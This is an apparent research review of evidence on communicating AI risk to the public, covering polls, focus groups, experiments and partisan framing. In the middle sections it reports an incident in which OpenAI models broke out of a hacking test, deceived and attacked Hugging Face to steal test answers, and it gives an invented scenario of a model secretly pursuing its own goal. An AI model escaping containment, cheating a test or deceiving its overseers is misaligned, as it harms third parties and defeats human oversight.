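These results may not transfer well to AI because, while a smoker can quit, no individual can make an AI company run safety tests. The remedy is political, so a campaign has to persuade people that a law would help and that their letter or vote could help pass it. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, told Transformer in *The AI safety movement needs normies* that the main task is to persuade people that they can make a difference, not that superintelligence is bad.

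Researchers could test this with the same four-group design that would separate job losses from profits, using a warning and an action instead:

extra effect of pairing = (both − action only) − (warning only − neither)

Suppose the share of people who email their representative is 2% in the control group, 3% among those who read only the warning, 5% among those who read only about the action, and 10% among those who read both. The warning adds 5 percentage points when people also read about the action, but only 1 point when they don't, so the extra effect of combining them is (10 − 5) − (3 − 2), or 4 percentage points. If the extra effect were zero, reading both would raise the share only by the sum of the two separate effects.

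*Ingredients of "a confusing cocktail"*, a survey of 981 American adults, offers some indirect support for the idea that coping matters. It compared four explanations for people's opinions of AI: trust, how they cope with the threat they see in it, media use and knowledge. Trust predicted opinions best, followed by coping. But the survey didn't suggest any action respondents could take, so it can't show whether offering one changes minds.

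### Suspicion of the speaker's motives

Trippenbach and colleagues report that in the Seismic Foundation's survey of five countries, 42% of people thought AI developers didn't have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did. This distrust is different from suspicion of hype, which is the belief that AI products are less powerful than companies say. Someone who thinks a company is reckless may find warnings about its products more believable.

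Suspicion also falls on campaigners who don't sell AI. The investor Marc Andreessen has called efforts to communicate AI risks "propaganda" funded by "unaccountable dark money", according to Transformer. Some people in the field understand why outsiders are wary. In an earlier survey of 17 AI safety experts, Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, said outsiders find it hard to trust people's stated motives when their actions look the same as seeking power. Daniel Filan, a researcher at the testing organisation METR, compared the situation to people who were very worried about climate change founding the three biggest oil companies.

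The suspicion that AI warnings are advertising calls for a different response from the suspicion that they serve wealthy donors. A campaign can address the first by using speakers who don't profit from AI, but people may still suspect an independent scientist of serving a wealthy donor. An experiment could give everyone the same warning, tell only some people who paid for it, and then measure both belief in the danger and trust in the speaker.

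### Whether alarm backfires

Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about extinction raised belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, so they did not backfire. An experiment in China seems at first to contradict this result. In May 2024, Liu and colleagues showed invented posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, to 102 university students. All 24 posts criticised AI, half in emotional language and half more calmly. Half were attributed to experts, such as scientists or the heads of AI companies, and half to popular accounts without expertise.

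After each post, the students rated how useful and how easy to use AI was, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Posts | AI is useful | AI is easy to use |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional | 4.83 | 3.95 |
| Calmer | 4.52 | 3.79 |
| From experts | 4.77 | 3.91 |
| From non-experts | 4.58 | 3.83 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that emotional criticism from credible experts makes people see AI more favourably. They suggest that students distrusted the experts or reacted against the strong language. But every group read negative posts, with no neutral or no-post group for comparison. If students would have rated AI's usefulness higher than any group did without the posts, say at 5.5, then all of the criticism lowered their opinion and the emotional posts lowered it less. The experiment can show that ratings were higher after one kind of criticism than another, but not that any of it backfired.

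The differences are also small, between about 0.1 and 0.3 points, and they concern usefulness and ease of use, not danger. A person may fear AI because it seems useful to criminals or employers. The emotional posts made the students more anxious about AI, by about 0.7 points when a non-expert had written them and about 1 point when an expert had. A campaigner who wanted people to take the risk seriously might call that a success. These last estimates are less certain than they look, because the analysis treated about 2,400 ratings from only 102 people as independent.

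Messages about AI risk could also backfire politically, even if people who read a single message don't react against it. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that some of the least sensible voices became prominent in 2023 and 2024, using language that sounded like religion or science fiction. He thinks this made a backlash inevitable, and that by 2025 AI's opportunities rather than its risks were driving many political decisions.

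The essay offers this as an impression. Governments had other reasons to change course, including elections and lobbying. Public opinion moved the other way. According to TechSpot (2026), Pew found that 52% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in 2026, up from 37% in 2021. If alarming language caused a backlash, it was among politicians, not the general public.

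### The reported fall in concern

*Money wins quiet fights but votes win louder ones* reports that the Seismic Foundation's five-country survey found that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, despite more talk of existential risk. This figure is often repeated and, if correct, would suggest that warnings have failed badly.

The foundation's publications don't support this. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work there, cite the same survey and write that concern about loss of control has held steady at around 60% in various polls. They add that some other polls suggest a decline in concern about AI harms, but give neither of the two figures. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), the press release for the survey, mentions neither a fall in concern nor an earlier round of interviews. It says concern about AI is about to break into the mainstream.

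The two figures may come from different questions. If one poll counts everyone who is at least somewhat concerned and a later one counts only the very concerned, the share reported as concerned can halve without anyone changing their mind.

Other repeated surveys also suggest such a fall is unlikely, at least in the United States. *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)*, from Rethink Priorities, found that Americans worried more about AI in 2024 and 2025 than in 2023. In the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys, the share of respondents who named AI unprompted as a possible cause of extinction rose from about 12% in April 2023 to 15% a year later, then to 24% and, in the latest update, 34%.

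None of these measures exactly matches concern about losing control. *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* calls the Observatory's method rough, because some participants don't take the questions seriously or contradict themselves. The surveys also cover only Americans, so they can't rule out a fall in Europe. Even so, campaigners shouldn't cite the drop from 67% to 36% unless somebody produces the two polls behind it.

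### Whether alarm encourages violence

Critics of extinction warnings also worry that a few people might respond with violence. On 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters and reportedly found a document listing the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about existential risk from AI and had posted 34 messages in a forum run by PauseAI, which condemned the attack.

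Transformer suggests that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of raising the alarm before building a movement that could turn fear and anger into political action. This is an extreme form of the fear-appeal problem, since someone who believes in a deadly threat and sees no peaceful remedy may consider a violent one. As a counter-example, the article notes that climate campaigners have warned of catastrophe for decades, yet oil executives have not faced the violence one might expect if such warnings reliably radicalised people.

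How a campaigner talks about the remedy may matter as much as the warning. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him saying the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He later said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down. Much of the online praise for the attack on Altman's house came from people outside the AI safety movement, so anger at rich executives may have contributed more to it than fear of extinction.

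Transformer cites no study for either side of the argument, and neither Hoes and Gilardi nor Kestin and Soares measured support for violence. Researchers could add a question on whether violence against AI companies is ever justified, but many people who say yes would never attack anyone. If a warning reached 50 million people and drove one in ten million to violence, there would be five attackers, and a survey of 10,000 people would almost certainly include none of them.

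## Real incidents and scenarios compared with abstract arguments

Some of the Americans who rejected the 2023 statement on extinction thought that AI could not cause such harm or that the idea was science fiction. From July 2026, campaigners could cite a real event against those objections. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes how OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when the models broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026), the models were trying to steal the answers to the test.

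### The dial tests

Engagious held its first round of dial tests with conservative and liberal men and women on 28 and 29 July and its second on 13 and 20 August. The script that worked with all four groups had four steps:

1. Present harms: lost jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and loss of privacy.
2. Emerging problems: the Hugging Face incident, including the model's use of deception.
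3. Future dangers: people using AI to cause a catastrophe or to control others, and AI threatening humans by itself.
4. Specific rules: the Department of Energy would test AI systems for risks, companies would have to report incidents and install a "kill switch", and the government would tighten export controls on chips. States could pass safety laws if Congress did nothing, and citizens would have more say over data centres.

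Engagious had expected the familiar harms to make the unfamiliar ones credible. In July they didn't, at least with conservatives, though liberals found the warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei fairly convincing. After the story of the incident replaced those warnings in August, participants no longer saw the future dangers as far-fetched scaremongering. Most had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. They compared it to *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*, perhaps because the new script included an admission that the subject sounds like Hollywood.

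The incident seems to have changed what people believed more than what they wanted the government to do. In July, participants already supported all six rules, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly in both rounds and preferred specific measures to "more regulation" because they mistrusted bureaucracy. In August, some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government would enforce them competently. Some conservative men worried that American rules would not restrain China, but most of them favoured a binding international agreement.

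These results are suggestive at best. Focus groups are small, the dial scores are unpublished, and participants were not randomly assigned to the old or new script, so the August groups may have been easier to persuade from the start. The firm also replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber, which had failed because users didn't think it was happening to them, with the argument that AI is dehumanising, which did much better. An audience that agrees with the opening of a script may be more willing to believe the rest.

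OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July, a week before the first round, and three days later it still would not say when it would release more details, according to Fortune (2026). Its full account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), appeared on 26 August, after both rounds. Coverage of the incident probably explains little of the change, since most of the August participants had not heard of it, but other AI news could still have made them more receptive.

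### Opinion after the incident

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that the share of liberals concerned that AI could end humanity had risen from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026, while the share of conservatives had barely moved, from 45% to 44%. If the story had the same effect on the whole country, conservatives should have become more worried too.

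This comparison is only a rough check on the dial tests. It spans three years, so conservatives' concern could have fallen before the summer and then recovered. A person can also find a catastrophe plausible without worrying about the end of humanity. And people get news in fragments, while the focus groups heard a carefully written account from beginning to end.

Opinion on AI in general also changed little. In the Quinnipiac University Poll of September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. In the same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried about models acting on their own to harm people. A story about a runaway model therefore addresses a common fear, though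 most people worry more about humans misusing AI.

### Arguments and scenarios tested on experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* directly compared an abstract argument with a vivid scenario in an experiment on AI experts. Its author, Severin Field, emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. Each read one of the four texts, chosen at random: Russell's summary of the case that advanced AI may not do what people want; Joy's warning, which is mostly about technologies other than AI; Aschenbrenner's emotional scenario of very rapid progress in the near future; or the neutral *WIRED* article, which served as the comparison.

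Participants rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale before and after reading. Afterward, they were slightly less inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated and slightly more inclined to think technical researchers should be concerned about them. Neither change was statistically significant, and the four texts had similar effects. Participants found Russell's text the most plausible and convincing.

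The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text if the groups were equal. A simple comparison of two groups of that size can reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.85 standard deviations, or roughly one point on the five-point scale. Comparing each person's answers before and after makes the test more sensitive, but probably not enough to detect the quarter-point effects that Hoes and Gilardi found with thousands of participants. There was also little room for change on the last statement, since 77% of the experts already agreed with it before the reading.

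The written comments suggest why vivid scenarios may work poorly with experts. Besides the complaints about naive extrapolation, one participant objected to "the usual dramatic narrativization of events" and said there was no evidence. Experts who react this way are suspicious of dramatic stories, whereas the conservatives in the focus groups found a story more convincing than the word of three company heads. But the focus groups heard about a real incident and the experts read predictions, so the results don't show that experts and the public respond differently to the same message.

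### Scenarios, videos and demonstrations for the public

No published experiment appears to have tested whether *AI 2027*, the best-known recent scenario, changes the public's views. Videos about AI risk have drawn more than a million views each, but view counts measure attention rather than changes in opinion, and people choose what to watch. The Existential Risk Observatory found that videos changed estimates of extinction risk more than articles did, but the videos and articles had different content. Campaigners have shown legislators live demonstrations of dangerous AI abilities, but nobody seems to have tested them on ordinary voters in a controlled experiment.

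There is better evidence on the effects of general warnings. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, had 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other major harms. One passage compared the potential power of AI to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, readers were more pessimistic about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. The Bayes factor, which measures how much more likely the data are if views changed than if they didn't, was about 147,000 for AI's effect on society and 37 for safety testing.

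The Hugging Face story bears most directly on the belief that humans might lose control of AI, and the result for that belief was inconclusive. The researchers used different statements about control before and after the reading, which makes a small change harder to detect. They also didn't compare these readers with a control group.

The loss of confidence in testing could be a problem for campaigners, because their messages usually call for more testing. Readers who conclude that tests don't work may see little point in a law requiring them. An account of a model escaping during a test could have the same effect, although participants in the dial tests still supported government testing.

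Hou and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether human-like descriptions of AI affect readers. They gave more than 700 other people neutral articles in two versions, one with phrases such as "how they think". The wording made little or no difference. This suggests the Hugging Face story would work about as well without words like "escape" and "deception", though nobody has tested those words in an account of an incident.

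The strongest recent experiments on scenarios concern subjects other than AI risk. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, built a system that helps people write a story about their own life after an imagined event. In one experiment, with 1,007 Americans, the event was a 14-month wait for a specialist doctor after cuts to science funding. In another, with 894 people, it was a cyberattack on satellites. The researchers compared the personal story with a fixed story by an expert and with unrelated writing done using the system. The table shows the differences, measured in standard deviations.

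| Topic | Compared with | How close the risk felt | Support for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | Fixed story | +0.36 | +0.16 |
| Science funding | Unrelated writing | +0.80 | +0.10 (could be chance) |
| Satellite security | Fixed story | +0.38 | +0.54 |
| Satellite security | Unrelated writing | +0.90 | +0.67 |

The personal stories made both risks feel much closer, but they clearly changed policy views only on satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected this because satellite security divides people less than science funding does. They had also switched to a more detailed measure of policy views, which may explain part of the difference. On science funding, the effect on policy views came almost entirely from people who knew little about the subject. Similarly, newcomers changed their estimates most after the Harvard talk.

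A personal scenario about AI might work like the one about satellites, because few people have thought much about how a loss of control would affect them. But making the danger feel closer in time was not enough in Menon and Zhang's experiment on job loss. They concluded that their results challenge the assumption that immediacy mobilises support for regulation, according to UC Merced. Knowing when something will happen doesn't help people picture how it would affect their own lives.

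### Why a real case may persuade

Real cases are easy to remember, so the availability heuristic should make the danger seem more common, as may have happened with the teenage suicide cases. But a memorable image isn't enough by itself. In the experiment by Bingaman and colleagues, pictures of killer robots, which most people could already imagine, had no clear effect on their own.

A story also gives the steps between cause and effect. The 2023 statement gives none, and a reader who can't think of a way for AI to cause extinction will probably conclude that there isn't one. An account of a model that found a way out and broke into another company to get the answers to a test shows how a harmless goal can lead to harmful behaviour.

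A real incident also rebuts the claim that such a thing couldn't happen. The Hugging Face incident directly addresses the objections of people who rejected the 2023 statement because they thought AI was not yet a threat or was incapable of such harm. It gives the larger group, who thought other problems mattered more, no reason to change their minds. It also leaves a large gap in the argument, because a model hacking a company to cheat on a test does not show that it could or would kill anyone.

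Lakshya Jain of The Argument compares AI to abortion. Polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights across the United States, would be unpopular, but they did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it in 2022. He also notes that voters oppose banning automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. Both examples fit the idea that people react to a danger once it becomes real, though abortion was already a major political issue and AI is not.

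Researchers could test how much it matters that an event really happened by giving everyone the same account of a model escaping from a test. They would tell one group that it had happened and another that experts thought it could. Because both groups would read the same details, any difference between them would come from knowing the event was real.

### The conjunction problem

Details that make a prediction more convincing also make it less likely to come true. A story comes true only if every part of it does, and the chance of two things both happening can't be higher than the chance of either one:

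P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B if A happens)

People often judge a detailed scenario more likely than a broader event that includes it, an error the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the conjunction fallacy. In the early 1980s, they asked one group to estimate the chance of a flood killing more than 1,000 people in North America, and another group to estimate the chance of an earthquake in California causing such a flood. The second group gave a higher estimate on average, even though every such flood in California is also a flood in North America. The earthquake made the disaster easier to imagine, and people mistook that ease for probability.

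The table applies the rule to an invented AI scenario with invented probabilities.

| Detail added to the story | Chance, if everything above it happens | Chance of the whole story so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI does most of the research at a leading company | 60% | 60% |
| One of the resulting models secretly pursues a goal of its own | 40% | 24% |
| The company releases the model anyway | 50% | 12% |
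| The model causes a catastrophe | 25% | 3% |
| It does so by shutting down power grids | 20% | 0.6% |
| This happens in 2029 | 20% | 0.12% |

Adding the power grids and the date to the outline helps readers picture it, but also lowers its probability from 3% to about 0.12%. Someone who finishes the full story thinking it will probably happen has been misled, even if every step is reasonable.

Sceptics can make the opposite mistake of concluding that catastrophe is very unlikely because one detailed story is. Catastrophe could happen in many other ways. If four other routes each had a 2% chance, and no two of the five could happen together, the total chance would be 3% + 4 × 2%, or 11%. Sceptics can also get too low an answer when they multiply the chances of each step, if they forget that one step can make the next more likely. For example, a company that has handed most of its research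 to AI may be less able to notice a hidden goal.

A campaigner can avoid misleading people by presenting a scenario as one example of many and giving a probability only for the broad danger. Real incidents don't need this precaution as long as the account sticks to what happened. Each extra detail about the attack on Hugging Face makes the story more vivid without making it less likely to be true, because the attack has already occurred. If the speaker goes on to describe what the next model will do, each added detail again makes the account less likely to be true.

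### How incidents and predictions can fail

Opponents can say that a company staged or provoked an incident. The Hugging Face case gives them some grounds for this, because OpenAI had set the model a hacking test and, as Willison notes, had turned off its safeguards. A sceptic could fairly say that the model had been told to hack and did so. OpenAI was also slow to release details, so people could suspect that it was advertising how powerful its models are.

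The best reply is that the victim, Hugging Face, discovered the attack itself. According to Booth, the company announced on 16 July that it had suffered an unusually automated attack, and it reported the attack to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026) reports that its chief executive later called the incident "very weird and unprecedented". Demonstrations designed by campaigners have no such independent witness, and viewers may suspect the campaigners of choosing the prompts that gave the most frightening answers. Publishing every attempt, including those in which nothing alarming happened, would help.

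Predictions with dates also let opponents present the whole argument as refuted if the date passes without the predicted events. *AI 2027* has a year in its title, and many people will remember the year better than any caveats about uncertainty. Because of the conjunction problem, a detailed forecast will almost always get something wrong, even if the general danger is real.

Incidents may also become less persuasive as they become more common. The story shocked the August focus groups partly because it was new to them, and it will be new to fewer audiences after months of coverage. Booth describes the immediate consequences of the attack as limited. A series of such incidents could persuade people that runaway models are a nuisance companies know how to clean up, or it could convince those who had dismissed the first one as a fluke. No study has followed the same people through several incidents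 to see which happens.

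## How Republicans, Democrats and other partisan groups respond

Republicans and Democrats have similar priorities for AI policy but differ more on whether AI is developing too fast. When AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 American adults in late September 2026, 64% thought it was. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans gave this answer. Similar shares of the two parties wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation. According to Fortune, Republicans cared more about economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats cared more about environmental harm.

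Other polls have mostly found smaller gaps. In May and June, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

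The AI Policy Institute also polled likely voters in places with close races in the 2026 elections, including 2,830 in ten House districts in January and 3,969 in eight states with Senate races in February (*New Polling*). In both polls, 81% preferred "regulatory guardrails", while 8% in the districts and 6% in the states preferred no regulation.

Both parties can easily agree on a choice like this. When the institute offered it again in June, it defined guardrails as safety measures that would stop AI from helping to make bioweapons or evading human control. It defined "no regulation" as leaving users with all responsibility for illegal activity and giving companies no new duties. Republicans who dislike most regulation could still prefer the guardrails, and 77% of Republicans chose them.

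Views differ more by age and AI use than by party. In the June survey, 61% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI, but the figure ranged from 41% of people under 35 to 73% of those 65 and over. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's February and March survey, 45% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative impact, compared with 46% of people who don't use AI and 34% of heavy users.

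### Arguments for and against government testing

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation asks participants to read a short briefing on a policy and rate arguments for and against it before they recommend what their elected officials should do (*Regulating Artificial Intelligence*). Experts from each side check that the material is balanced and includes the strongest arguments, according to the program's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

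In July and August 2025, the Program for Public Consultation asked 1,202 adults about a proposal for AI that makes important decisions, such as who gets a loan, a job or medical cover. The proposal would require such systems to pass a test by the government or an approved independent body before anyone could use them. *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the programme's report, gives the share of each group that found each argument very or somewhat convincing.

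| Argument | Republicans | Democrats | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **For testing** | | | |
| Government should prevent harm, as it does with new drugs | 83% | 86% | 74% |
| Companies chasing profit cut corners on safety | 86% | 84% | 79% |
| An AI program wrongly accused thousands of people of fraud | 86% | 84% | 78% |
| Companies use AI to exploit customers, for instance by rejecting insurance claims | 85% | 83% | 72% |
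| AI is often biased against minorities, older people and women | 77% | 79% | 69% |
| **Against testing** | | | |
| Federal officials could put their own bias into the tests | 73% | 69% | 59% |
| Industry can deal with risks faster than government | 69% | 60% | 58% |
| Companies are already liable if their AI causes harm | 66% | 60% | 58% |
| Companies that harm customers lose business | 66% | 54% | 54% |
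| Caution slows innovation and raises costs | 65% | 57% | 53% |
| **Favoured the proposal in the end** | 84% | 81% | 63% |

On average, 83% of both Republicans and Democrats found the arguments for testing convincing, while 68% of Republicans and 60% of Democrats found the arguments against it convincing. Republicans still favoured the proposal at least as often as Democrats did. At least 57% of Republicans must have supported the tests even though they found the warning about biased officials convincing.

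That warning was the strongest opposing argument in both parties. This is consistent with Engagious' focus groups, where conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. The weakest argument for testing was about bias against minorities and women, but Republicans rated it almost as highly as Democrats did.

Independents were the most doubtful group, and a campaign that looks only at the gap between Republicans and Democrats would miss them. They were less convinced than either party by arguments on both sides, and over a third opposed the proposal. They had also heard less about AI, and 21% had heard nothing about recent developments, compared with 8% of Republicans and 6% of Democrats.

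The ratings can't show which argument changed anyone's mind, because the programme had no control group and no record of people's views beforehand. The proposal was also about everyday decisions rather than catastrophic risks.

The Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground 2026* (2026) comes closer to covering catastrophic risks. In a national survey of 2,509 adults in February 2026, 82% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans favoured an international treaty to regulate large-scale AI. In May and June, the programme surveyed 11 competitive states and 28 competitive House districts, where Republican support for the treaty ranged from 63% to 85%. Some of the district samples had only about 400 people, so the extremes are partly due to chance.

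### Safety statements against innovation statements

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) used a simpler design to test the themes of the Human Statement, a set of principles for keeping people in charge of AI. In February 2026, 1,004 likely voters read pairs of short statements, one stressing safety and the other innovation, and chose the one they agreed with more in each pair. FLI's *AI Principles* (2026) gives the full wording.

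The safety statement won every time. Its narrowest win was on monopolies and the concentration of power, by 69% to 16%. It won by 77% to 11% on human control and by 80% to 10% in a final pair that combined all the themes.

These totals limit how far the parties can have disagreed. Republicans made up 37% of the sample, so even if everyone who chose the innovation statement in the final pair was a Republican, only about 27% of Republicans would have chosen it.

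Everyone in this test saw both versions, so the result measures preference rather than persuasion. Safe to Say, a service that drafts and checks messages about AI policy, calls it an A/B test in *Every recommendation has been stress-tested*, but an A/B test shows each person only one version, chosen at random.

Each statement also combined several claims. The safety statement on human control called for an off switch and honesty from AI companies, while the opposing statement called for AI to "run with more independence" without mandatory human oversight. Someone who wanted both faster innovation and an off switch had to choose the safety statement.

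### A message for the British left and right

In Britain, AI policy has to appeal to voters of more than two large parties. Reform UK, on the populist right, and the Green Party, on the left, have both gained many voters from the governing Labour Party. The *UK Compass*, based on a December 2025 survey with a weighted sample of 2,774 adults, found that only one of the frames it tested appealed to both Reform and Green supporters. It presented AI regulation as a way to limit the power of technology billionaires. Even among Reform voters, a majority preferred this frame to a pro-business alternative.

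The frame may work because people across the political spectrum expect AI to make the rich richer. In the survey, 68% thought AI would mainly benefit the wealthiest households and corporations, and 10% thought it would benefit the working or middle class. Green and Reform voters differ more in how much they trust the state. Among people leaving Labour, those who still trusted the state to act tended to move to the Greens, and those who didn't tended to move to Reform. An attack on billionaires could therefore appeal to both groups, while a plan for a powerful new regulator might put off some Reform voters.

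But people chose between only two frames, so some Reform voters may have picked the attack on billionaires because they disliked the pro-business version. Greens and Reform voters may still agree on other things, since most of the public wanted stronger laws on AI safety.

The researchers also ran a dial test of five policy messages. The most persuasive ones named someone responsible, a tangible consequence and a clear remedy. Hopeful messages without a named actor or a concrete plan did well while people listened, but their ratings fell sharply on reflection and they divided people by party. With only five messages, it is hard to tell whether the structure or the subject made the difference.

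American voters share some of this resentment. In a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters, Democrats and Republicans agreed that the public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide the future of AI (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). But in Blue Rose Research's tests, promising to stand up to Trump and Big Tech billionaires over data centres did little to help Democratic candidates. Naming Trump may have put off Republicans who would have welcomed an attack on the billionaires alone.

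### "Standards", "regulation" or "ban"

Some advisers tell campaigners to ask for "standards" and avoid the words "regulation" and "ban". *Safe to Say* claims that a single word can reduce support by 9 to 20 points. It says that "regulation" makes conservatives think of freedom versus control, while "safety standards" suggests a level playing field.

The evidence comes from climate research. Safe to Say credits it to the Potential Energy Coalition, a group that tests climate messages, and to research on more than 60,000 people in 23 countries. Its own tests of AI messages use 17 computer models to predict how audiences such as journalists and policymakers' staff might react. No people take part in these tests, and Safe to Say describes them as a screening tool, not a poll.

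The effect may be different for AI. Climate policies can ban things people already own or want to buy, such as petrol cars and gas boilers, whereas a ban on AI systems that nobody has built yet takes nothing away from most voters. Climate policy also divides Americans by party much more than AI does, so conservatives may react more strongly to the vocabulary of climate policy.

The closest test on AI is the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, which offered voters three choices between two policies. One of the policies was a ban on building more powerful AI systems until research had proved them safe.

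| Choice | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% to 8% | 82% to 7% | 77% to 9% |
| Ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% | 73% to 11% | 56% to 24% |
| Guardrails or ban | 66% to 21% | 64% to 26% | 69% to 18% |

Voters in both parties preferred guardrails to a ban, and the preference was slightly stronger among Republicans. But the two options differed in policy as well as wording. Only guardrails would let companies build more powerful systems, so voters may have rejected the ban because it went too far. A large majority of Republicans chose guardrails even though the question called them "regulatory guardrails", so the word "regulatory" evidently didn't put most of them off.

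A request to stop development can also be popular. In the same survey, 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. This is close to a temporary ban, but the question didn't use the word "ban". Support may also have been higher because this question covered only AI smarter than humans, while the ban would have covered any system more powerful than today's. People also tend to agree with statements in agree-or-disagree questions.

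Other polls have found majority support for more strongly worded proposals. In FLI's survey, 69% agreed that developing superintelligence "should be prohibited" until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports similar support for a bill that would pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

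Support for a ban also depends on the alternative. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 57% preferred banning local data centres to allowing them with no AI rules. When the alternative was to allow data centres whose AI systems had guardrails, support for the ban fell to 38%. That 19-point drop is as large as the effect Safe to Say attributes to changing a word.

To test the words themselves, researchers would have to describe the same law to everyone, such as one that prevents companies from releasing a model that fails a safety test. They would call it a safety standard for one group, a regulation for another, and a ban on unsafe models for a third. If the advice is right, support should be highest in the first group, and the differences should be larger among Republicans.

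### How party cues could divide voters

Voters who know little about an issue often take their view from a party or politician they trust. Views on AI are vulnerable to this because most people have thought less about AI than about taxes or abortion. In the September poll that Gold reports, AI ranked last among 13 issues voters cared about.

Until recently, politicians gave voters few such cues on AI. Trump opposes slowing AI development because he fears China would gain an advantage, while the heads of several AI companies have called for a slowdown. According to Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach* (2026), Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws scrambled political positions on AI because voters in both parties and almost everyone in Congress had opposed blocking those laws.

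Democrats are also looking for a position on AI. The September poll was for a new organisation founded by Alex Bores, a New York Democrat whose run for Congress the AI industry opposed. *Give the American people a say in how AI develops* (Gioino, 2026) says Bores wants his party to agree on AI. A common position could make AI rules more likely when Democrats hold power, but it could also lead Republicans to see those rules as Democratic.

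So far, few Republican voters have followed Trump in opposing state AI laws. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, six months after his order, 20% of Republicans wanted to stop states from regulating AI, compared with 16% of Democrats. The question didn't mention Trump, and many Republicans may not have known his position.

The partisan divide may be growing. The gap between the parties on whether AI is moving too fast was 5 points in YouGov's poll and 22 points in AP-NORC's poll about four months later. That difference is probably too large to be due to chance alone, but the two organisations used different samples and wording.

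The Maryland surveys offer a better comparison, because the same programme asked about similar policies six months apart, before and after Trump's order.

| Policy | Republicans, 2025 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2025 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test AI before it makes important decisions | 84% | 78% | 81% | 82% |
| Let the government audit such AI | 82% | 73% | 78% | 77% |
| Require labels on deepfakes | 83% | 89% | 81% | 88% |

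Republican support for government tests and audits fell, while Democratic support hardly changed. Support for labelling deepfakes rose in both parties, so Republicans did not turn against all AI rules. A party cue against government oversight might produce this pattern, but the participants were different each time, and that or changes to the briefings or arguments could also explain it. Nearly three-quarters of Republicans still supported audits.

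Neither party has yet won the public's trust on AI. AP-NORC found that 23% trusted Democrats more to handle it, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. An NBC poll in March had also found the parties almost level, with 20% preferring Republicans and 19% Democrats, according to The Washington Times (2026). This lack of trust may slow a partisan split over AI, but people can adopt their party's position on an issue even if they don't think the party handles it well.

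To measure the effect of a cue, an experiment would describe the same policy to everyone but name a politician to only some of them:

added party gap = (Democrats − Republicans, with the name) − (Democrats − Republicans, without it)

Suppose 82% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans support safety tests when nobody is named, a gap of 4 points. If 88% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans support them after reading that Trump is opposed, the gap is 28 points, so reading about his opposition widened it by 24 points.

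No published experiment of this kind seems to have tested AI safety rules. Toscano and Stone's experiment varied a candidate's party, but it measured the effect on votes, not on support for the policy. Demand Progress (2025), a progressive advocacy group, came close in a poll on preemption. It told Democrats that Trump and some Republicans were behind a bill to stop states from regulating AI, then asked how this affected their view. It also asked how they would feel about the Democratic leaders Chuck Schumer and Hakeem Jeffries if the two supported it. But the poll had no comparison group that read about the bill without the names.

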